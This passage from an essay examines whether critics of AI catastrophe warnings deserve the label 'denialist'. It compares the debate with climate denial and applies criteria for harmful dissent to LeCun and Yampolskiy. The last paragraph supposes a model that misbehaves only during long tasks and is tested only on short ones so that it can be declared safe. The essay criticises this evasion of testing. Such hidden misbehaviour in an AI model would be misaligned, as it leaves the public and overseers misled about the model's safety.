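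This is a fair complaint about people who predicted that AI would soon stop improving. But Bregman's evidence against them, such as test results and Anthropic's revenue, shows only that AI is capable and popular, and AI could be both without threatening anyone's survival. VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* also uses "denial" for doubts about what AI can do. The comparison with climate denial is weaker still for people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, because they reject a forecast, whereas climate deniers reject a finding that scientists have confirmed in several different ways.

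Bender (2026) had already objected to the label before Bregman's essay. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, she replies to two earlier critics that calling people denialists is a way to dismiss them out of hand, as if they were frightened or ill-informed. She rejects the assumptions that AI's promoters share with those who predict doom, and wants to discuss the harm companies do in making and selling these systems. She is right that working on one problem doesn't mean denying another. But the harm AI does now is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

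Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, fits the label even less well. He dismisses extinction within five years but thinks AI poses many real risks. He also defends Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee who had warned of extinction, against false claims about his career. Such personal attacks can frighten people out of speaking, so they have more in common with Congressman Barton's letter to Michael Mann than LeCun's arguments do.

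Others use the climate comparison against people who warn of AI catastrophe. dossier.today's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* claims that they are copying climate activists, whose predicted disasters didn't happen by their deadlines. A failed prediction is a good reason to distrust whoever made it, but it doesn't refute climate science, let alone a separate argument about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares complain on their website, *If Anyone Builds It*, that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger without offering much of a counterargument, though LeCun, for one, has offered several.

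### What an outsider may conclude

Neither claim meets all four conditions, so Biddle and Leuschner's account gives an outsider no grounds for calling either one detrimental to inquiry. The claims could still be harmful, because dissent can do harm without meeting the conditions. Le Bihan and Amadi look for skewed science that reaches the public effectively. Both men reach large audiences, but nobody has shown that either skewed any research.

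She can still give less weight to LeCun's assurances because he has a financial stake in the answer, and to Yampolskiy's figure because his argument doesn't support it. To find out what would change their minds, she can ask LeCun whether he would worry if agents defeated a serious attempt to contain them, and ask Yampolskiy how many years of safely running AIs more capable than people would lower his estimate. But she has no reason to ignore their arguments or want either man kept off an expert panel.

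The conditions would be more useful for judging safety tests. Suppose a developer knows that its model misbehaves only during long tasks, tests it only on short ones and announces that it is safe. This would break a standard scientists in any field would recognise, because a test must be able to detect the problem it is meant to find. The developer would avoid a costly delay, and the public would bear most of the risk. The test would have the same fault as the bisphenol A studies that used insensitive rats, and an outsider could identify that fault without knowing how likely catastrophe is.
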